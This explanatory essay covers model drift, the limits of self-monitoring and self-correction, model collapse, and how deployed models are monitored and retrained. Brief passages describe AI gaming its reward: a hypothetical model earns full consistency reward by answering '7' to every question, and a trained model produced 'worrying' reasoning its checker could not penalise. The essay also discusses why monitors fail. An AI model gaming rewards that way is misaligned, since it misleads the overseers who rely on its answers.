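Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of a model in public use. From 2008, Google estimated how common flu was from people's searches. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates were far too high. The usual explanation is partly concept drift. News coverage led healthy people to look up flu, and Google had changed its search page to suggest more health-related searches, so the same query had become weaker evidence that the person typing it was ill.

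### The ranking holds and the probabilities slip

Medicine has some of the best long records, because hospitals usually find out what happened to their patients. Researchers there measure how well a model ranks patients and how well it is calibrated. Ranking is usually given as the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient who goes on to have the predicted event above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens, so about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have it.

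*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) describes two studies in which researchers followed prediction models for about a decade. In one, they fitted several models of kidney injury to 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals. The models ranked patients by risk about as well in 2012, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but increasingly overstated the risk.

EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The formula was fixed, so surgeons must have been operating on patients with worse scores, which is covariate shift. A smaller share of those patients died, so the risk for a patient with a given score must have fallen, which is concept drift.

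More recent studies also find that a model can keep ranking cases well while its forecasts of totals go wrong. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, then tested it without retraining on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The model used what the triage nurse recorded to predict which patients would need a bed. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, averaged 0.875 over the six years, slightly better than in training. But its forecast of beds needed per day was off by 7.42 on average, ranging from 0.47 in the best quarter to 13.1 in the worst. Regular retraining reduced the average error to between 4 and 4.5 beds.

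Small errors can add up to a wrong bed forecast even when the model still ranks patients in the same order. The hospital saw about 208 emergency patients a day. If the model is off by 3.6 percentage points in the same direction for every patient, the forecast will be off by seven or eight beds.

Kopanitsa's *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, and nobody altered the models in that time. One predicted which ward patients would soon need intensive care. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71.

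The patients had hardly changed. Falling calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results that weren't ready when the model ran. These associations come from one organisation and four anonymous systems, so they don't prove the cause. But *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) cites nine real examples in which a change in how staff measured an input upset a model's calibration. A model may therefore become less well calibrated just because staff record data differently.

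A model's calibration can also be poor when its inputs appear unchanged. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) reports a calibration slope of only 0.58 in a later group of patients, although neither the model's six inputs nor the rate of thirst differed significantly. With just 152 patients, the cause may have been the model fitting its original data too closely rather than drift.

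### When fewer bad outcomes look like decay

The US Veterans Health Administration calculates a weekly risk score for more than five million people, estimating each veteran's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the original formula to 27.8 million yearly records. Performance didn't drift significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By the 2020 scores, the share of patients with scores in the top tenth who went into hospital or died had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%.

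Most of this decline probably happened because bad outcomes became less common, not because the model went stale. In both years, the score picked out about 48% of the veterans who went on to have a bad outcome, but this group shrank from 3.8% to 3.0% of all veterans. That change alone would have lowered the share of flagged veterans who had a bad outcome from 18.3% to about 14.5%. It would also explain why Kolla and colleagues couldn't reduce the drift by retraining the model without the 19 inputs that had shifted or mattered most. Whatever the cause, the score wrongly flagged about 18,000 more people, which matters to the staff who act on it.

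*A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* (2026) describes a similar case in finance. A precision-based score for its model was 0.881 over the first month but 0.777 over the full year. Over the same periods, the share of claims that insurers denied fell from 45% to 33%. A drop in that share lowers the score even if the model hasn't changed. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share, fell by only 0.035.

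Label shift can also accompany a real collapse in performance. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.924 on data from 2020 to 2023 and 0.586 on data from 2024, when the share of infections resistant to all the drugs had halved. The 2024 score is barely better than guessing, though the test had only 60 cases.

### Models that last

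Many models degrade slowly. In *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* (2022), drift lowered AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03 in models that predicted readmission to intensive care, compared with 0.16 in a kidney-injury model. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) used Hong Kong records to train the same kind of model separately on each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested each one on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data scored 0.852, the one trained on 2017 data scored 0.878, and the best, trained on 2013 data, scored 0.881.

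These results are a serious objection to any claim that models go bad within months. But they concern ranking, which held up in EuroSCORE's field and in the Australian hospital even as the predicted probabilities became inaccurate. A doctor who uses the Hong Kong model to decide which patient to see first could probably leave it alone for years, but an administrator who wants to forecast deaths with it would first need to know how well calibrated it is.

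Some subjects hardly change. Seven times eight will always be 56, and the rules of chess rarely change. But most useful work mixes permanent knowledge with knowledge that goes out of date. Preparing a tax return, for example, requires arithmetic and also the current tax rates, which governments often change.

### Language models and the date their training stopped

A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date, and its stored knowledge describes the world up to then. Much of what changes afterward is concept drift that the model's inputs don't reveal. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" is worded the same before and after an election, so the question doesn't show that the stored answer is out of date.

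Search largely solves this problem for single facts. A frozen model can name the new prime minister if it can look up today's news. This is a strong objection to premise 2 as people usually state it.

But search shifts the upkeep from the model to the pages it reads. Somebody or something has to keep those pages current, or the model will pass on outdated information, as Pan and colleagues' maintenance assistant did. The model also may not search at all if its stored answer seems complete. And looking up facts doesn't necessarily help an agent operate a website whose buttons have moved.

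### When the software around an agent changes

An agent depends on far more software than a chatbot does. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the maintenance of agents that operate computers into three parts. Model maintenance covers retraining and other updates to the model itself. Environment maintenance covers redesigned screens, new permission prompts, changed tool interfaces and reordered steps. Ecosystem maintenance covers the plugins, add-on skills and registries that other people publish and revise. An agent can therefore fail at a job it did the day before because someone else updated a plugin. The paper categorises these problems but doesn't measure how often such failures happen.

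Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, measured one part of it. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. The first five run from the early web to today's, with its pop-up advertisements, and the sixth is a plain, minimal layout. The 231 goals and the underlying data were the same in every design, so only the software surroundings varied. These are the success rates, in per cent, of a small open model, Qwen-3 4B, reading the pages as text:

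| Training on these sites | Design 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (modern) | 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Design 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on the oldest design raised the agent's score by one point on that design and lowered it by nine on the modern one. An agent that worked from marked-up screenshots was even more sensitive to the design, scoring from 2.6% to 21.4% across the designs without any special training. People scored 97.1% on every design.

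The bottom row of the table is evidence against premise 2. After training on five designs, the agent did almost as well on an unseen sixth, so varied training can prepare a model for some changes before they happen. But Ishmam and Marino tested only small open models, the best of which completed 38% of the tasks, and their first five designs span decades of change, so the results don't show how a much stronger agent would handle one new menu.

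### How much of premise 2 is left

Conditions change almost everywhere models are used, but drift shortens the time a model can run unattended only if it pushes the model's errors past the owner's limit before the planned interval ends. The veterans' score ran for about three years before its performance drifted significantly, and a pandemic followed. The ward model's calibration worsened within six months.

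An agent's failures often come from whatever changes fastest in its surroundings. Shifts in what customers like are unlikely to cause problems for an agent that orders stock over a long weekend. But if the supplier redesigns its checkout page on Saturday morning, the agent may order nothing, or order everything twice, until somebody comes back on Tuesday.

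## Ground truth and why a system cannot supply all of it itself

The agent that orders stock over a long weekend may have a confirmation number in its logs even if the order failed, because the logs don't show what is happening at the supplier's warehouse. Somebody can find out by checking Tuesday's delivery. According to premise 3, noticing and repairing errors always requires some outside information like this.

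### Where the right answers come from

Ground truth sometimes comes from a sensor, as when a thermometer shows whether yesterday's forecast was right. In other cases, people wait for an outcome, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, or pay an expert to label an X-ray. Engineers write tests that run a program and compare its output with what it should produce. Mathematicians can use proof checkers, programs that verify that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by accepted rules.

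A bank that makes five-year loans may not know for years whether its model judged an applicant correctly, and by then the model will have judged thousands more. The bank also never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so even more repayment data won't show whether the model is wrongly rejecting good borrowers.

Expert labels take a long time to produce. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that a model misreads fewer than one scan in 1,000. Even if the model makes no mistakes, a radiologist has to check about 3,000 scans, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each.

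The labels may be wrong too. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 98% of the time, the expert who marks it is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 93.2% of cases, so the model's measured accuracy will be lower than its true accuracy. When they disagree, the model will be right 72% of the time. If the hospital retrains the model to match every label, it will teach the model the expert's mistakes.

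Tests and proof checkers are fast, use few resources, and rarely apply their rules incorrectly, but they check only the requirements people thought to write down. For example, if a test checks only that a sorting program's output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

### Two runs with the same record

Li and colleagues call their formal version of premise 3 Proposition 1. Let $\sigma$ be a system's internal record, and let $E$ be its surroundings, including facts that never reach the record. A monitor $M$ reads $\sigma$ and returns one of two verdicts, "on course" or "gone wrong". A perfect monitor would return the right verdict for every run that could occur. The proof takes four steps:

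1. Suppose that two runs, $(\sigma, E)$ and $(\sigma, E')$, could both occur. Their records are identical, but only the second run has gone wrong.
2. The monitor reads only $\sigma$, so it returns the same verdict, $M(\sigma)$, for both.
3. A perfect monitor would have to return different verdicts.
4. So $M$ gets one of the runs wrong.

Adding more monitors of the same record can't solve this, even if they vote or debate. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because it has the same chance of landing heads in both runs. The proof applies to monitors of any size or intelligence.

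Li and colleagues give the everyday example of a reference in a paper's bibliography. It lists authors, a title, a journal and a year, and looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. A checker can't tell from the bibliography alone, but can find out by searching the literature. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers early in 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist.

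An agent can have the same problem when it acts. Suppose a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a nickname that another system translates into an address. If the alias leads to service B instead, and B returns the same responses A would have, the agent's logs will show a successful update. Only information about which service answered can reveal the mistake.

### What the proof leaves open

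The argument depends on step 1. Li and colleagues say that anyone who applies the proposition has to show that two such runs could occur in the particular deployment. Sometimes they can't. If a program only sorts a list of numbers, for example, the record contains both the original list and the result, so a monitor can check the result from the record alone.

Li and colleagues also work out when extra information is enough. Let $Z$ be whatever an outside source adds. A correct verdict based on $\sigma$ and $Z$ exists exactly when no two possible runs share the same $\sigma$ and $Z$ but require different verdicts. An owner therefore needs to observe only enough of the world to separate the runs that would otherwise look alike. A library database can do this for the reference, and an authenticated identity for the service can do it for the alias, without a person looking at each case.

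The proposition also rules out only a monitor that is right every time. Suppose that of every 100 references that look alike, 98 are real. A monitor that accepts them all will be right 98% of the time, and no monitor that reads only the paper can do better. In general, if $\pi(\sigma)$ is the chance that a run with record $\sigma$ has gone wrong, the lowest error rate that any such monitor can achieve is

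$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\pi(\sigma),\, 1-\pi(\sigma)\}\big].$$

This may be low enough for many purposes. The unattended interval already allows for some risk of failure, so a proof that certainty is impossible doesn't by itself limit how long the interval can be.

But someone, or some program, must have looked up a sample of references to get the figure of 98 in 100. The figure can go out of date if authors switch to a writing tool that invents references more often but formats them just as neatly. Using probabilities therefore still requires ground truth, but only for an occasional sample rather than for every case.

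A monitor can also certify only the cases it can decide from the record and abstain on the rest, which prevents errors but causes interruptions. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and its monitor abstains on 3% of them, a person or another system has to settle 30 cases a day. The agent can run unattended only if a machine settles those cases or if they can wait.

Li and colleagues prove a second limit, that no algorithm can determine for every system, from its description before it runs, whether it will keep its goal forever. Their proof constructs systems that abandon their goal only if some other program eventually stops, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will stop. This limit matters much less to an owner who is leaving for a weekend, because the owner can simulate the system for a fixed number of steps in known surroundings, though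 the surroundings are rarely known that well.

### Asking a model to check its own answers

Engineers can test premise 3 by asking a language model to review its own answer. Early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. On school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

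Huang and colleagues showed that some earlier studies reporting large gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. A model could get most of this gain without understanding its mistakes. Each question has five options, and a model that was told when it was wrong and then guessed at random from the remaining options, up to twice, would reach 87.9%.

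Newer models do better, so the title of the 2023 paper is now too strong. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several correction methods across a range of models. One method, Reflexion, lowered average accuracy on school mathematics from 86.5% to 67.6% when the models had no outside tools, but raised it to 89.9% when they did. Another, Self-Refine, raised accuracy on harder mathematics from 75.1% to 81.8% without tools. Adding methods without tools made little difference to the performance of DeepSeek-V3, a reasoning-trained model, probably because it had already learned to check its work during training.

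*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest evidence about when it helps for a model to recheck its own answer. One of the paper's tasks, SAT, is to find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Another, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of expert-level questions, here in multiple-choice form. The table shows percentages of all questions.

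| Model | Task | Right at first | Wrong, then repaired | Right, then spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logical formulas | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Expert questions | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Logical formulas | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Expert questions | 16.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Logical formulas | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
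| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert questions | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

This is roughly what Proposition 1 predicts. The formula and the proposed values are both in the record, so the model has everything it needs to check its answer. But an expert question often depends on a fact that the record doesn't contain, and the model has only the same knowledge to draw on when it looks again. Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 10.6% of the answers and spoiled 9.3%, so it gained little from the second look.

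Some of the gains may come from the extra computing rather than from self-criticism. Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviewing an answer with asking for several answers and taking the most common one. Huang and colleagues had found that voting could be the better use of computing. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer, 83% when copies debated and produced nine answers between them, and 88.2% with a vote over nine answers.

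A model can fail to correct its own errors even when it has the information it needs. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes earlier work by Tsui on a "blind spot" in which models correct errors in text from elsewhere more readily than errors in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" prompted many of the missing corrections. Tsui traced the problem to training data with too few examples of correction, which engineers can fix. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reviews evidence that the numbers a model computes internally carry information about the quality of its answer, even when the model expresses a different level of confidence. A monitor that reads those numbers could catch errors that the written answer doesn't reveal.

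Better models may not be better at correcting the errors they still make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. It proposes that strong models no longer make shallow mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are harder to fix. If this is right, an owner can't assume that a model that makes half as many errors will also correct a larger share of them.

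### Training each model on the last one's output

Self-correction feeds a model its own answer back once or twice. Researchers have also trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare kinds of data disappear first, and eventually the output looks little like the original data.

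Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease. Each model learns the mix of texts perfectly and then writes 1,000 texts for the next model to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 texts mentions the disease, in which case no later model can mention it. After ten generations, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 84%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if this continues long enough, every text will be the same.

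They also trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text that the previous one had produced. The models became worse at predicting real articles. In a second series, they kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation, and the decline was minor. But Li and colleagues note that they also trained the models in the second series for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping real text.

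Few companies would throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore asked what happens if each generation trains on all the data so far, both real and synthetic (machine-made). For a simple linear model, the answer is exact. If $c$ is the first model's error, the error of the $n$th model is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c.$$

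After 100 generations, replacing the data makes the squared error 100 times as large, while accumulating it makes the squared error only 1.63 times as large. When data accumulates, the $i$th batch makes up $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error, and these contributions have a finite sum. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that collapse happens with probability one when data is replaced and that accumulation prevents it with probability one.

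Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same with small language models trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with model-generated ones increased the error, but adding the generated stories to the originals kept it level or reduced it. Image models still deteriorated when the data accumulated, though far more slowly than when it was replaced.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so the text that prevented collapse was machine-made. It worked because the researchers kept it and measured success by how well later models matched it. This is evidence for premise 3, since the later models needed a fixed reference that they hadn't produced, and against premise 4, since no person had to write that reference.

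Training on all the accumulated data takes more and more compute, because the hundredth model needs 100 times as much data as the first. If each model instead trains on a fixed-size sample of that data, some deterioration returns. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with two others and found that the decline it produced was "slow and gradual rather than explosive".

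Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*, proving that in a regression model even 1% synthetic data can prevent ever larger training sets from improving performance. But with plenty of data, the minimum error in their formula is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. At 1%, it is only one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone, and at 50% it is a quarter. The proof is consistent with the result for accumulated data, because an error can stay within a limit without falling to zero.

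Dohmatob and colleagues also define "synthetic" broadly, as any data that follow a different pattern from the truth. This sometimes includes human data. An expert who consistently misreads one kind of scan would set a minimum error in the same way.

In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (2025), Fu, Wang and colleagues prove that errors grow exponentially when models train recursively on synthetic data without enough real data. They propose that models make up for the shortage by verifying their own synthetic data. This check may stop a model from losing what it has already learned, but it can't supply new facts, such as who won last week's election. The theory of model collapse mostly assumes a world that stays the same while the models train.

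### Where a program can mark the answers

Games, mathematics and programming are the best cases against premise 3. When a chess program plays against itself, the rules determine who won, so the program can learn from millions of games without a person judging the results.

Engineers now train language models in a similar way, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program marks the final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. People usually supply the problems and the correct answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed that step by having the model invent its own problems.

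The model writes a short program and an input, such as a program that reverses a word and the input "robin". A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, executes the program on that input and records the output, "nibor". The model then practises three kinds of task: predicting the output, finding an input that gives a stated output, and writing a program that fits several examples. The interpreter checks the answer in each case.

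The model also earns a reward for inventing useful problems. If $\bar r$ is the share of its own attempts that succeed, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. A problem it always or never solves earns nothing, because the model would learn little from practising it. The model therefore has to keep inventing harder problems as it improves.

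This training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people scored 48.6. The coding model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every practice problem had been about code. However, a general-purpose version of the same model got slightly worse on one of the coding tests.

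People still did a lot of work before the training began. The starting model had already learned from a vast body of text. Zhao and colleagues chose the three kinds of task, designed the rewards, and excluded programs that used certain risky software packages or gave different outputs when run twice. But nobody has to mark answers while the method runs. Li and colleagues accept that outside checks during a run can become extremely rare when a program can verify every output.

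Whether premise 3 holds in this case depends on what counts as the system. The interpreter is outside the model, and the model would learn much less without it. But the interpreter is part of the system that an owner would leave running, so a system can supply its own ground truth for tasks like these.

The interpreter can determine what a program does, but not whether a customer needed that program. It also scores only the answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained a different model, Llama 3.1, by the same method, the model occasionally produced reasoning that they found worrying, and the interpreter could not penalise it. Similarly, an agent that keeps a company's accounts can verify that every column adds up, but it needs a delivery record or a warehouse camera to know whether the goods on an invoice arrived.

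### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

For questions whose answers no program can check, an engineer might reward a model for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on. Majority voting improved GPT-3.5's mathematics, so the idea is reasonable, and a small calculation shows how much it can help.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 80 of them it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 20 it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 56%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 80% without any outside information. But it now gets the other 20 questions wrong every time, and more training of the same kind can't correct those answers.

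A model rewarded for giving consistent answers can also earn the full reward by answering "7" to every question, even though a program that checked the answers would mark nearly all of them wrong. Rewarding a model for confidence has the same flaw, because the model can become more certain without being right more often.

The training also removes a useful warning sign. Before training, the model's attempts disagreed, and a monitor could have used the disagreement to send doubtful questions to a better source. Afterwards, all the attempts agree on every question, so a monitor cannot use the votes to tell the 20 wrong answers from the 80 right ones.

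## Monitoring and retraining deployed models

A dashboard can show no problem with a model whose votes all agree, even if a fifth of its answers are wrong. Engineers who maintain a deployed model therefore track several signals, from the format of the incoming data to the model's accuracy on a hand-checked sample. The signals that are easiest to collect are usually the least useful for judging whether the answers are right.

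### From data checks to rollback

Take a bank that uses a model to decide which card payments to block as fraud. Its monitoring pipeline might look like this:

| Step | What happens | Needs correct answers? | What people usually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | A program looks for missing or impossible values | No | Write the rules |
| Input-drift tests | A program compares recent payments with older ones | No | Choose the inputs and thresholds |
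| Output statistics | A program tracks how many payments the model blocks | No | Decide what range is normal |
| Accuracy on a sample | A program compares decisions with confirmed outcomes | Yes | Investigate the sampled payments |
| Alarm | A program alerts the staff | Depends on the signal | Respond |
| Diagnosis | Someone works out what went wrong | Often | Most of the work |
| Rollback | A script restores an earlier version | No | Decide what to restore |

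A data check can reject a payment dated 2062, but it will accept a payment of 3,000 yen that another program has recorded as £3,000, because people sometimes spend that much.

Input-drift tests compare whole batches of data. A common one, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, looks at one input at a time, such as the amount paid. For each amount, it compares the share of payments below that amount in the old and new data, then finds the largest gap. If each batch contains 100 payments, the gap has to reach about 19 percentage points to count as more than chance. With a million payments in each, 0.2 points is enough. A large bank will therefore get alarms about changes too small to matter, while a small shop could miss a big one. If the bank tests 40 inputs a day with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it should expect two false alarms a day even when nothing has changed. Naveed and colleagues point out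 that tests like these need no labels, but the shifts they detect may not affect the model's accuracy.

Changes in a model's output statistics are ambiguous. If a bank's fraud model starts blocking 3% of payments instead of 1%, either fraud has increased or something has broken, and the bank has to investigate some of the payments to find out which.

*Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, by Murphy and Underwood, discusses the work of running and maintaining deployed models, which is called MLOps. To set an alarm threshold, engineers need a measure of the model's quality whose normal level stays steady enough, and many models don't have such a measure.

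An alarm also doesn't identify the cause of a problem, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair. In the hospital ward model that Kopanitsa followed, calibration worsened as more test results arrived late or not at all. Retraining might have adapted the model to a faulty data feed that needed fixing.

Engineers usually roll back ordinary software by reinstalling the last version that worked. Murphy and Underwood note that with a model, engineers first have to decide whether to revert the program that serves it, the model itself or its data. Building a new large model instead can take months and cost millions of dollars. Rollback also doesn't undo drift. If fraudsters have changed their methods, last year's model will probably catch even fewer of them than this year's.

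### What it costs to notice a fall in accuracy

Only correct answers show directly whether accuracy has fallen, so the owner needs to know how many to collect. Let $p_0$ be the model's accuracy when it went into service and $p_1$ the lower accuracy that the owner wants to notice. The number of labelled cases needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2,$$

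where $z_\alpha = 1.645$ gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and $z_\beta = 0.842$ gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall.

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Labelled cases needed | Expert's time at five minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 45 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 150 | 12 hours |
| 93% | 820 | 68 hours |
| 94% | 3,100 | 260 hours |

The owner needs roughly four times as many labels to notice a fall half as large. A clinic that can label 20 cases a week would need about two months to notice a fall to 90%, but three years to notice a fall to 94%. These figures also assume the expert is always right.

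Monitoring a model that detects rare events takes far larger samples. To tell whether its model now catches 90% of fraudulent payments instead of 95%, a bank needs a sample containing 150 frauds. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, it has to investigate about 150,000 random payments to find that many.

The same arithmetic limits staged releases, in which engineers send a small share of requests to a new version before they replace the old one. A firm that gets 5,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version needs two months to collect 3,100 cases. Users may change their behaviour during that time. Murphy and Underwood add that other models running at the same time can influence the new version, which leaves no stable baseline.

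Checking a deployed model more often produces more false alarms. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, a year of weekly checks on a model that hasn't changed has a 93% chance of producing at least one.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy without them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no such method can work for every kind of change in the data. Even an owner who knows the old data perfectly, and knows exactly how common each input is now, can't work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model without an assumption about the shift that is strong enough to determine $P(y \mid x)$, the chance of each answer given the input.

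Suppose a flu clinic's model diagnoses flu in every patient who coughs and in nobody else, and is right 80% of the time at first. Then the share of patients who cough rises from 23% to 38%. If this happened because flu has spread (label shift), the model is still right 80% of the time. But if each coughing patient is as likely to have flu as before (covariate shift), the model is right only 68% of the time. The clinic can't tell which has happened from its unlabelled records, because they look the same in both cases.

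Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method based on the model's confidence in its answers. If a model gets 10% of its labelled test cases wrong, the engineer finds the confidence level that 10% of all the test cases fall below, say 0.7. If 18% of this month's unlabelled cases fall below 0.7, the model's estimated accuracy is now 82%. On benchmarks of images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, it would fail for the model that prices flats, because that model's confidence wouldn't change when rents rose.

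Other methods also depend on assumptions. Importance weighting gives more weight to the old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, which works only if each input still has the same right answer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such methods under strong assumptions about the source of the change, whereas real data can contain a changed population and faulty records at once. According to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), engineers often use disagreement between models as a warning sign. But models trained on the same old rents will probably agree on an outdated price.

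A small number of labels removes much of the need for assumptions. In the method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a second model labels a large batch of new cases, and a small sample with true labels corrects for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(\tilde x_j), \tilde y_j\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) - \ell\big(f(x_i), \tilde y_i\big)\Big].$$

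Here $f$ is the deployed model, $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $y$ is a true label and $\tilde y$ is a label from the second model. For example, suppose the error rate over 10,000 cases is 6% when measured with the second model's labels. On 200 hand-checked cases, it is 5% with those labels but 9% with the true labels, so we add the difference of 4 percentage points to get a corrected estimate of 10%. This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, although a bad one makes it less precise.

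The false-alarm rate also stays below the chosen limit however often the owner checks, which solves the problem with weekly checks. But the method tracks the average error rate since deployment, so it can be slow to notice a late failure. If a model has a 5% error rate for 100 weeks and then a 15% error rate, the average takes 25 weeks to reach 7%. The owner could restart the average every quarter, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

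### Systems that keep running while they fail

Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey by the Institute of Ethical AI and Machine Learning in which half of the practitioners said they didn't monitor their model's performance in production. This suggests that running models without monitoring is common, but the survey counted people, so it doesn't show what share of models are unmonitored.

An unmonitored model can keep returning answers on time and in the right format after many of them have become wrong. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes how such problems build up. It argues that the model is only a small part of a working system, and that the surrounding data pipelines, settings and connecting code create maintenance costs that grow over time, which it calls technical debt. A model combines all its inputs, so changing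 one can alter the effect of the others. Another team may also be using the model's outputs without telling anyone, so improving the model can break that team's system. The paper suggests comparing how often a model predicts each outcome with how often that outcome occurs, but acknowledges that a model that always predicts the average would pass this check.

*Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* describes how Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada (2026) used AI coding agents to build a catalogue of 68 research programs that updates itself every day. It scores each program out of 100 on signs that outsiders could use it, such as a licence, examples and a README (the file that introduces the software). In an early version, if a busy server refused the request for a README, the catalogue recorded that the program didn't have one and deducted 20 points. If the catalogue couldn't log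 in to one of its sources, the output could still pass validation because it contained records from the others. A failed run could also overwrite the last good copy of the data.

None of these faults made the catalogue crash. Yoshimi and colleagues changed the catalogue to count failed requests, and an automatic run now stops if it has made at least five requests and more than 20% have failed.

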